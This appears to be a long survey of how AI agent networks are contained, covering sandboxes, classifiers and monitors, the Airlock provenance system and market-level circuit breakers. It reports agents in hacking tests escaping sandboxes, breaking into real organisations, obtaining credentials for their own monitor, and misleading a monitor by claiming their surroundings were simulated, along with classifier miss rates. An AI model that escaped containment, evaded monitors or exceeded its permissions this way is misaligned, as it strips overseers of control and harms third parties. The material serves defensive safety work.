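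### An agent that repairs live systems

Microsoft faced a harder version of the problem with its Azure SRE Agent, which needs access to live cloud systems to investigate and repair faults in them. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explain their approach in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), written after a year of running the agent in production.

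Mehta and Agarwal use the familiar restrictions, such as narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but found these insufficient. If a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still running the system. Mehta and Agarwal assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by its own mistake or because a planted line in a log misleads it. Neither an instruction in the prompt nor a control inside the environment that the agent can inspect or change can rule this out. They therefore moved control into the runtime, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its actions.

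They reserve human approval for actions that are irreversible and have serious consequences, and try to make as many other actions as possible safe enough to run without approval. This is bolder than Amazon's read-only arrangement for Kiro, but harder to get right, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Restarting a server usually isn't, but it can be if the server's memory holds the only copy of some data.

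The gateway in the Fermat experiment follows the same principle, because it ran outside the agents' sandboxes.

### What Anthropic changed after its own incidents

By the time of the Fermat run, Anthropic had learned from its own failures. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its records of past hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August. In each case, the agent's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's environment was mistakenly left connected. The agents acted alone and had no contact with each other.

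Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused the tests and added others:

- A new classifier watches for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- The riskiest internal hacking tests moved to stronger sandboxes, and Anthropic has its own models look for ways out of them.
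- Outside testers must confirm that a sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, keep access keys outside it, and monitor the agent live.
- Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.

Testers should also now write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of telling the agent that it has no access. An agent that is told it has no access but finds that it does may conclude that the internet is a simulation, as two of the models did. In the fourth incident, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. A working way to stop would have been a simple safeguard, but the faulty set-up didn't provide one.

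In September, Anthropic tested whether its existing checks would have caught the first three incidents. It ran the auto-mode classifier, which acts beforehand, and an offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have blocked | Would the later review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
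| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The classifier did worst with the research model, perhaps because that model's attack looked like the ordinary exercises the classifier is instructed to allow. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

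OpenAI's incident seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases at roughly double the cost. Anthropic reports that its new blocking classifier reliably catches this behaviour, but it built that classifier with these incidents in mind.

Later review can also take months to find a problem. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. Before that summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests. In the Fermat run, the monitor reviewed every action.

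### Is a sandbox enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) mainly aims to assess other people's arguments on this question. He starts with the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September, OpenAI paused training of its newest internal model after an agent contacted a chatbot outside its environment. Green suspects there are many more such cases, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

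Of these incidents, only what happened at OpenAI shows that a properly closed sandbox can fail. Agents there broke out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. In Anthropic's four cases, people had left a gap in the sandbox, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of them. In a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. These other cases suggest that people often don't close the sandbox, either by mistake or because the work requires a connection.

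Anthropic holds that no single layer can contain a team of agents. Suppose an agent that tries to escape has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in its sandbox, and a classifier misses 17% of attempts. If these failures are independent, about one attempt in 600 succeeds. That is good protection against one agent, but if 1,000 agents each tried once, one or two would still escape on average.

Layers of safeguards are also hard to keep independent. They add much less protection if the same stolen password opens several of them, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

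A sandbox can probably provide most of the protection for work like the Fermat proof, provided that somebody tests its gateway as thoroughly as its walls. When an agent has to deal with strangers, the sandbox limits the damage, but the agent's own conduct matters more. Anthropic accepts this in its September assessment, where it says it expects Claude to behave properly even when every other safeguard has failed.

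### What containment costs

Forkast reports that auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. At one action per agent per minute, that would mean nearly 7,000 needless blocks over the whole Fermat run, or about seven per agent. An agent in auto mode can try something else after a block, so each one causes little disruption. A false alarm from the new escape classifier is more disruptive because it ends the task.

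Too many alarms also tire the people who review them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Some checks don't suit some jobs. The company leaves both auto mode and its hacking classifiers out of its security tests because they would flag too much of the activity the tests are meant to examine.

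Each check probably adds little delay. If the classifier took half a second and an agent acted once a minute, checks would take up less than 1% of the agent's time. Pauses delay work far longer. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August.

Sandboxes limit usefulness most when the work's needs keep changing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes them as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who lose patience can turn off permission requests entirely, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. A strict sandbox may therefore lead some people to work with no protection.

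Isolating an agent can also make it less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside.

Sealing an agent inside a machine also makes it harder for people to monitor. Companies install security software to detect suspicious activity on their employees' computers, but that software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. This was less of a problem in the Fermat run, because the company that sealed the sandboxes also ran the monitor. A business that installs someone else's sealed agent has to wait for the logs, and that wait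 adds to its response delay.

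## Airlock: stopping a fault after it has spread

A sandbox or a pre-action check can stop a forbidden action, but wrong information may pass through both and reach other agents before anyone notices. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for that situation. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock works out which other agents have used it, stops the harmful actions that could follow, and lets unaffected work continue.

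### Why stopping the source is not enough

The main example is a smart home. A planner agent writes a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and turns a desk lamp on and off. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The assistant gets a request every two seconds on average, and about 30% of requests involve the lamp. Its answers draw on a shared memory of the conversation, so once it has read a bad schedule, every later answer is affected.

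Suppose the schedule contains a wrong entry and the alert comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. In the median run, 15 of the 81 tasks were contaminated by then, meaning they had used the bad schedule directly or through another task. Seven wrong lamp commands had already taken effect. Another 13 could still be prevented, and the first was due 7.6 seconds later.

Deleting the schedule at that point would change nothing, because its contents are already in the assistant's memory. Cancelling queued commands would hardly help either. In the researchers' other workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and the rest would come from work that had not yet run.

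Earlier defences for agent networks mostly act on the source of a fault. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to identify agents that an attacker has corrupted, using the agents' messages and the links between them. The system then cuts those agents' outgoing links before the next round of conversation. In a test with 65 agents, 51% were behaving wrongly after three rounds without the defence and 12% with it. But the researchers acknowledge that some agents are already corrupted by the time the system identifies an attacker. Cutting a link also can't recall messages already sent over it.

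*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) removes the most unusual agent from a discussion after each round. In tests with groups of three to seven agents, accuracy on maths problems fell from 55% in the smallest groups to 46% in the largest. With no defence, groups of seven scored 37%.

A filter can also try to catch an error before anyone reads it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one outdated statement in six popular agent frameworks, and in five of them it reached every agent. In their model, β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from a given neighbour in one round, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error again, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. An error grows at first if

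βρ > δ.

When every agent in a group of *n* hears from every other, ρ is *n* − 1. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for this kind of group. With five agents, βρ is 1.48, about 59 times δ. If agents corrected themselves no more often than this δ implies, a filter would have to push β below 0.00625 to keep the error from growing.

Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back for correction. It kept the planted error out of the final result in 89–94% of runs, depending on how thoroughly it checked. When the filter detected errors but didn't block them, only 3% of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no defence.

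The opposite approach is to stop everything downstream. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that banks register which agents depend on which, and block every agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that fails a check. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, six others were blocked and ten kept running. This approach doesn't require a record of what each agent has read, but it also stops agents that never used the faulty output.

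### Permissions that can only narrow

Airlock runs on top of a system called EdgeCitadel, which starts the agents and controls what they can reach. When one agent delegates a task to another, the permissions can stay the same or shrink, but never grow:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent).

Here Grant is what the administrator allows that agent to do in general, and Scope is what it may do for the current task. If the parent may switch the lamps in rooms 1 and 2, and the administrator allows the child to switch those in rooms 2 and 3, the child can switch only the lamps in room 2. No agent the child delegates to can regain room 1. Each task also has a time limit and quotas.

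These limits reduce the damage a fault can do before any alert, but they can't stop the wrong lamp commands, because the assistant has permission to switch the lamp.

A supervising program at each site of the network enforces the limits. Agents never hold the passwords for devices. They send their commands to the supervisor, which checks each one again just before it runs. This final check uses the same software lock as an order to stop, so a command can't pass this check while the supervisor is applying the order.

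Ordinary agent frameworks often lack this protection. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them. In all five that can pause an action until a person approves it, a parallel action could take effect during the pause. Cancelled runs could also make changes after the framework reported them as stopped. With real language models in control, an action took effect during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

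### Tracing what used the bad output

Each supervisor logs the messages, files and commands that pass through it. A central coordinator combines the logs into a provenance record that links each item to whatever used it. The record also links successive turns of a conversation, since a later turn may depend on what an earlier one stored in memory.

Airlock follows these links forward from a flagged item. A task counts as contaminated if it used an item after that item became contaminated. If one agent reads a file at 10:00 and a contaminated agent rewrites it at 10:05, the first agent stays clean. The third agent in the smart home is also clean, because no link leads to it from the schedule.

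The record shows everything an agent received, some of which may not have influenced it. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats all of them as used. This is safer than missing an input that mattered, but it can mark a lot of sound work as contaminated. In one trial, three commercial coding agents revised a document together, and a slow server gave one of them an outdated version three times. Airlock, which was only observing, marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as contaminated.

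Once the trace is complete, Airlock defaults to full quarantine. It pauses every contaminated task, blocks its outputs, and holds every contaminated item and pending action. In the smart home, it halts each of the assistant's turns at the start. Quarantine takes very little computation, but it stops everything a contaminated agent does, including harmless work.

### Finding the cheapest place to cut

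Airlock's other response, the optimised cut, looks for a smaller intervention. It relies on an idea from the mathematics of networks.

In a set of points joined by one-way links, each link can be given a weight, which here represents the healthy work that removing it would interrupt. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from a chosen start to a chosen end, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total weight. Suppose a bad file reaches agents B and C, both of them send results to agent D, and D controls a valve.

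| Links removed | Cost |
|---|---|
| File to B, file to C | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| File to B, C to D | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| B to D, file to C | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| B to D, C to D | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| D to valve | 6 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 5. Blocking the valve itself has a weight of 6 because D also sends the valve healthy commands.

We can confirm that no cut costs less by treating each link as a pipe whose capacity, in litres a second, equals the link's cost. Three litres a second can flow through B and two through C, so five reach the valve. Any cut has to block all five, so it must cost at least 5. The largest possible flow always equals the lowest possible cost of a cut, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large networks.

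In Airlock, the start is the contaminated work now running, and the end is the protected effects, which are the actions the operator has decided must never come from contaminated work. Stopping contaminated work carries no penalty, while stopping healthy work carries a penalty that Airlock estimates. The calculation leaves out finished tasks. Over 40 simulated workflows, the full record grew from 310 items to 8,164, while the network used for the cut stayed below 400.

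Airlock removes links through switches, and one switch may remove several links at once. If these sets of links can overlap in any way, finding the best combination of switches may take impractically long. But Airlock's switches usually nest. For example, pausing the assistant stops everything it sends, including its device commands, while withdrawing its lamp permission stops only the lamp commands. When switches nest, a single flow calculation still gives the exact answer, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

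### Acting in time

A switch is useful only if it takes effect before the action it is meant to stop. Airlock therefore counts a switch as blocking an action only if

now + planning allowance + control delay < the action's deadline.

Airlock allows 50 milliseconds for planning and normally 400 milliseconds for the control delay, which is the time a command needs to reach a site and take effect. The first preventable lamp command is 7.6 seconds away, so there is plenty of time to stop it. If an action were due in 0.3 seconds, the switch would take effect too late, and Airlock would have to look for another way to stop the action.

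The 400 milliseconds is only an estimate. At the busiest site, one control command in a hundred took about 2.3 seconds or longer. The logs from different sites also arrive at different times, so an agent may have used the bad item without the coordinator knowing it yet. Airlock therefore holds more than it expects to need, and releases the excess later:

1. **Fence.** Airlock applies the first cut at once, and has the sites hold new output from any task that contamination could still reach. If an action is due too soon, or a later check fails, it also holds everything leaving the contaminated tasks. It then waits until the sites have confirmed the orders, brings its record up to date, and checks that no route to a protected effect remains.
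2. **Prune.** Airlock recalculates the minimum cut from the updated record. It releases the other temporary holds, but only after checking that those left in place still block every route. Withdrawn permissions stay withdrawn.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, no contaminated action can produce a protected effect once the check in the first step succeeds. The proof doesn't cover the interval between the alert and the successful check, which in the main tests had a median of 0.18 seconds and was under 0.55 seconds in nine out of ten runs.

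The researchers also delayed the control commands by one and four seconds. The median time to confirmed containment rose from 0.12 seconds to 1.15 and 6.17 seconds, respectively, but no faulty action got through. A version of the cut that ignored deadlines failed in one of 12 runs at the four-second delay. The timing condition makes sense, but a single failure is weak evidence of how much it matters in practice.

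### What happened in the smart home

The table shows what each policy let through after the late alert, averaged over five runs. The last column counts commands from the agent that never read the schedule, which a good policy should let through.

| Policy | Wrong lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Healthy device commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
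| Cut the planner's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Acting on the source was nearly useless once the fault had spread. Both of Airlock's methods protected the lamp without disturbing the healthy agent, but the optimised cut let almost every contaminated answer reach the users. It withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering from a memory containing the wrong schedule.

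The cut worked as the operators had specified, since they had listed device commands as protected effects but not answers. That may be acceptable for a desk lamp. If the assistant were telling people when to take their medicine, the answers would be the more dangerous output, and an operator who forgot to list them would get an intent mismatch even though the safeguard worked perfectly. Full quarantine stopped the answers too. No policy produced any correct answers after the late alert, because the assistant's memory was already contaminated.

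When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest policy, blocking the schedule, did best and kept all 45 answers correct. Each of Airlock's methods kept them all correct in only one run out of five, because in the others its hold arrived after the assistant had read the schedule.

A second smart-home experiment is better evidence for the optimised cut. Language-model agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby, switching real lamps and posting announcements. When the researchers corrupted one booking, the model that read it accepted it every time. Without containment, the runs on one model, Qwen, produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either of Airlock's methods, none of the six sets of models tested produced any after the alert.

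In that experiment, when the planner read the bad booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. With the optimised cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got the one about the affected room wrong. A contaminated agent can still be useful if the error affects only a small part of what it knows, but the users had no way to tell which answer to distrust.

### How Airlock compared with other controls

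Altogether, Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on a small test network, 161 runs of the meeting-room experiment, and 24,266 simulation records. In the main comparisons on the test network, simple programs stood in for the agents and followed identical plans under every policy. This makes the comparisons fair, but only the meeting-room runs show how Airlock performs with language models in control.

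The researchers compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. "Healthy work kept" is the median share of endangered but unaffected work that finished without being redone.

| Control | Runs with no faulty effect after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
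| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a saved state and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The main claim is that Airlock keeps 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other systems. This range comes from matched runs against three LangGraph controls. Two of the controls let no faulty actions through, and Airlock's gains over them were 82 and 96 points. The 68-point gain was over the third, which let faulty actions through in 12 of 18 runs.

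The benefit comes mostly from the provenance record rather than the mathematics of the cut. In the main set of 54 runs, a stripped-down version of Airlock held the contaminated items and actions but didn't pause any agents. It let no faulty effect through and kept a median of 94% of healthy work, compared with 83% for full quarantine and 100% for the optimised cut. Over 48 matched runs, however, the average difference between full quarantine and the optimised cut was only about four points, which could be chance. The cut also sent more than twice as many control messages.

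The cut was clearly better than full quarantine when faulty agents were spreading contamination as fast as the test allowed. It kept all the healthy work in all ten runs, while full quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 matched runs of simulations with spreading faults, the cut prevented faulty effects only slightly more often than full quarantine and kept slightly less work. Full quarantine is therefore a sensible default for most networks.

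The comparison with earlier network defences covers only what each policy did after an alert, because every policy received the same correct alert at the same moment. G-Safeguard's own detector checks for corrupted agents again after every round and might have flagged the assistant later. Xie and colleagues' filter screens messages before delivery, so it might have caught the error before the assistant saw it. The results show that blocking the source fails once other agents have used its output, but the tests did not measure how often a complete rival system would have let the error spread that far.

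Airlock also slows communication. Handing work from one agent to another took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 for A2A. Whole workflows still took within 8.5% of the time they took under A2A, because the agents spent most of their time working. The slowdown would be much greater in a network of agents that constantly exchange short messages.

### The alert has to come from somewhere else

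Airlock stops a fault from spreading further once something else has detected it, so it shortens only the part of the response delay that follows the alert. In the second round of the OpenAI incident, that part was about 2% of the delay.

EdgeCitadel can itself raise an alert when an agent exceeds its permissions or time limit. In a separate test, it detected 35 of 36 such faults, typically within a fifth of a second. But a wrong entry in a schedule doesn't break that kind of rule, so a person or another program has to recognise that the content is wrong.

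The alert should also name the right source. In the main tests it always did, because the researchers had planted the fault. Real alerts are more likely to point to a symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible sign.

Airlock can follow its record backwards from a symptom to find possible causes. In 36 runs where it had a single symptom to work from, it always ranked the symptom itself first and the true source second, so it started containment at the symptom instead of the source. This still stopped the harmful actions in 27 runs, because all of them were downstream of the symptom. In the other nine, the source had also fed separate branches of the work, which Airlock missed, and faulty actions got through every time.

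### Agents that go around the system

Both the trace and the proof depend on every message and every outside action passing through the supervisors. If two agents share a folder that no supervisor monitors, contamination can spread between them without appearing in the record. An agent that can operate a device through the manufacturer's website doesn't need the permission that Airlock withdraws. Khan proposes an external gate that blocks all the failures found in the six frameworks, but it depends on the same condition.

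Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't deliberately try to evade the system. They cite the OpenAI incident as a reason for building Airlock, but Airlock would fit that case poorly. OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions, and because they had learned to do so in training, there was no single bad item to trace. Airlock might still have made the attack harder, because its agents hold no device passwords that others could steal.

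Agents that are merely mistaken are a better match. The agents in Amazon's cloud outage were simple programs not designed to hide anything, though the timing of correct actions, rather than wrong information, caused that outage.

### More than about ten agents

The largest obstacle to using Airlock now is scale. It worked well with about ten agents on three hosts, but in a workflow with 63 agents, the coordinator couldn't keep up with the logs. With each agent on a separate site, log entries typically arrived between 52 and 91 seconds late. In 22 runs with various numbers of sites, Airlock never reached confirmed containment, and only one run had no faulty effect after the alert.

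The prototype at least detected that it was behind. It never marked a fault as contained, and it kept all its holds in place. But it can't hold an action until it has identified that action as contaminated. If the number of affected agents doubled every ten seconds, a one-minute lag would be enough for a fault to reach all 63.

The flow calculation and the control commands stayed fast, but the coordinator's single database was a bottleneck. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the database's work among several machines. This may well work, but they haven't tested it, and Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents was about 16 times as large as the one that overloaded the prototype.

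### What containment cannot undo

Airlock can't reverse effects that have already left the system, including any that occur between the alert and confirmed containment. The seven lamp commands sent before the late alert had switched the lamp. Someone can switch a lamp back, but if the assistant had sent seven emails or payments, containment would only have prevented more.

Going back to a saved state doesn't fix a fault that has already spread, and may make it worse. In testing, LangGraph returned to a point before the fault and ran the work again, which repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. Some repeated actions do harm, such as paying an invoice twice.

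Airlock also leaves the contaminated memory as it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods for AI agents, reports that most systems only detect or block unsafe behaviour and that repair remains unsolved. Wang, Yu and colleagues attempt such a repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026). Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the method traces the conclusions and actions that depended on it, keeps those with independent support, discards the rest, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer.

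The method produced a correct answer in 85% of 150 test cases, compared with 77% when an AI model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 27% of cases, compared with 12% with the AI judge. The method can also keep faulty information because it accepts partial support. For example, if a travel plan sets both a destination and a budget, a sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

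Repairing a fault can also trigger containment again. In the trial with coding agents, an agent had to read the outdated text to correct it, and Airlock then treated that agent's work as contaminated. Airlock recalculated its response 23 times during the repair. Zhan and colleagues conclude that people need a way to mark an item as repaired, which the prototype doesn't yet provide.

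## Proposals for networks that no single owner controls

Airlock needs an operator who can put a supervising program in front of every agent. When a company's agents deal with those of customers, suppliers or strangers, no one can do this. Each company can test its own agents, switch them off and read their logs, but it can't do the same with other parties' agents, even if a cascade is running through all of them.

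Networks of AI agents that no single owner controls are still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connect even their own agents to one another. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. Safeguards for these networks are therefore mostly proposals, and the evidence for them comes from mathematical models and older markets.

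### One purchase in three settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents share. One task, a company's agent buying servers, illustrates how the three differ.

Under singular governance, one organisation owns every agent. For example, a company's purchasing agent asks its stock agent how many servers the company needs and gets approval from its budget agent. The company sets all the permissions, can test the whole chain, and can stop an order at any time before it goes out.

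Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, such as those of an online marketplace. In one of the study's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 there. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, much as Amazon's slow Enactor relied on an outdated check, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Although the company made the mistake, it can't reverse the deal alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

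An open environment has no agreed rules. An agent might find a seller on the web with hundreds of good reviews from other agents, but a single agent may have written them all under different names, which is known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every stranger's agent as possibly hostile.

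| | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see all the records? | The company | The marketplace, if members must share them | Nobody |
| Who can test the whole network? | The company | The members together | Nobody |
| Who can stop every agent? | The company | The marketplace can shut agents out, but not switch them off | Nobody |
| Who can undo the purchase? | The company, until the order goes out | The seller, or whoever settles disputes | The seller |

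A company can also move into a less controlled setting without noticing. If it builds a help desk for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the network now includes an agent the company knows nothing about.

### Controls for a shared market

Reid and colleagues describe how a market could become unstable even when each agent serves its user correctly. In their example, many households use agents to find the cheapest energy supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then does the same.

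No single household or supplier can see this pattern, so most of the controls in the study belong to whoever runs the market.

| Control | Who operates it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory delay between decision and action | The marketplace | Nothing; it always applies |
| Cooling-off period before a deal becomes final | The marketplace | A buyer or seller objects |
| Slowdown or pause in trading | The marketplace | Unusually many agents switch supplier or act alike |
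| Limits on use of a shared resource, then a general pause | The marketplace | Total use passes a threshold |
| Suspension of particular sellers | The marketplace | Supposedly independent sellers' prices move together |
| Caps on one agent's actions, spending and use of tools | Each company | The agent reaches its cap |

The breakers are graded so that a weak signal triggers a mild response. The marketplace needs data from every member to operate them, and Reid and colleagues propose making data sharing a condition of membership.

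The study gives no thresholds, but a simple example shows how one might work. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of switching supplier on a given day, independently of one another. On average, 100 will switch each day, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 200 switches in a day would almost never happen by chance. The marketplace might slow switching at 200 and pause it at 1,000.

Such a count shows that the agents have a common reason for switching, but not whether the reason is a fault, since a genuine bargain would also make them all switch. Prices that move together are just as ambiguous, because higher wholesale costs affect every seller.

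### What a compulsory delay achieves

In the doubling model from the start of this account, a delay lengthens the doubling time. Suppose a problem would double every ten seconds, but each round of spreading requires a transaction that now has to wait ten minutes. The doubling time rises to 610 seconds. If people take five minutes to respond, the problem grows by about 40% instead of a billionfold. Even if they take an hour, it grows only about 60-fold.

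Delaying transactions helps only if the problem depends on those transactions to spread. If agents can pass on a false price in a message, delaying purchases doesn't slow the message.

Reid and colleagues expect delays to damp feedback loops, but a delay can also make swings worse. People adjusting a slow shower often turn the tap too far, because they are reacting to water that left the heater some time ago. Suppose a supplier in the energy market has enough cheap power for 5,000 households, and 100,000 agents decide to switch to it in the same minute. With a fixed one-day delay, all the orders take effect together the next day. The day's warning helps the supplier only if it can see the waiting orders and is allowed to withdraw the offer.

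A random delay may work better. If the marketplace spreads the orders evenly over the day, the first 5,000 take effect within 72 minutes. The supplier can then raise its price, and the other agents can reconsider if the rules let them cancel. The study reports no test of either kind of delay with AI agents.

### A separate economy for agents

A more ambitious proposal is to build the market around these controls from the beginning. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, which safety work on one model at a time could miss. They propose placing agents in "virtual agentic sandbox economies", markets whose designers decide what may enter and leave.

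The degree of separation can vary. In a sealed economy, agents have no connection to the internet, real money or critical infrastructure. This is the safest design, but the agents' work can't benefit anyone outside until someone releases it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a permeable sandbox with a fixed list of monitored channels. Agents get outside information through approved gateways, and people review their payments, messages and code before these affect the real world. The researchers concede that a busy network could produce more requests than people can review, and that capable agents might manipulate the reviewers.

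In a permeable sandbox, the buyer's and sellers' agents could negotiate the server purchase freely, using prices that arrive through a gateway. Their agreement would have no effect outside the sandbox until a person at the buying company approved the order. If that person noticed a mistake in the negotiation, they could reject the order before it did any harm.

The plan has four layers, since the researchers expect any single measure to fail sometimes.

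| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market rules | Verified identities, permanent records, fees, deposits, circuit breakers |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop it, its own sandbox |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, staged attacks |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

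Several of the market rules use money to discourage harm. Suppose agents share a database, and one fills it with near-copies of existing entries, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Under the proposal, an agent submitting text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, while one adding something new would pay little. Small charges on every interaction would discourage agents from sending thousands of pointless requests.

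For risky tasks, an agent would also have to put down a deposit and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent. The less often the overseer catches misconduct, the larger the deposit has to be. If cheating earns an agent's owner $1,000 and the overseer catches one case in ten, the deposit has to exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few honest small businesses could afford large deposits, so better detection, which allows smaller ones, would also open the market to more of these businesses.

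The proposed circuit breakers trip when transactions between agents jump, one group takes over a resource, or agents create new tools unusually fast. They first raise costs or limit requests for particular agents, and can eventually pause all non-essential activity. Before activity restarts, overseers classify the problem and contain it if necessary. Stopping an agent must also stop any work it has passed to others, so the system has to track delegated tasks.

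Tomašev and colleagues describe a design, not a working system, and say that many of the measures still need development. Some parts of the design already exist. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents worked behind a gateway, and Airlock has traced and stopped harmful actions in a small network. But each of these systems had a single operator, and neither was a market.

The layers may also not fail independently, since an error in a shared transaction record could mislead monitors, breakers and investigators alike.

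### Why a shared fault does not average out

Both proposals rely on watching agents and keeping groups of them apart. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) examines mathematically how much such measures can achieve. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

Copies of one model can all fail together, as in the earlier example of 1,000 identical agents. A bad update to the model could cause this, and Nagaraj and Lee work out how such a shared fault affects the average harm.

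In the simplest version of the model, agent *k* causes harm

*L*ₖ = *J* + *ξ*ₖ.

Here *ξ*ₖ is harm from the agent's own mistakes, which are independent of other agents' mistakes and average μ. The shared fault, *J*, adds harm *M* to every agent with probability *p*, and otherwise adds nothing. The average harm across *K* agents is

*J* + (*ξ*₁ + … + *ξ*_K)/*K*.

As *K* grows, the second term approaches μ. But *J* stays the same, because each added agent has the same fault.

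Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst periods. If these are the worst fraction *q* of all periods, and *p* is no larger than *q*, the expected shortfall of a large network approaches

μ + *Mp*/*q*,

while the average over all periods is only μ + *Mp*.

In the paper's example, *M* = 1, μ = 0.15, *p* = 3% and *q* = 5%. Over 100 typical days, the fault strikes on three, when harm averages 1.15 per agent. On the other 97 days it averages 0.15. The worst five days are the three with the fault and two ordinary ones, so the expected shortfall is

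(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.75,

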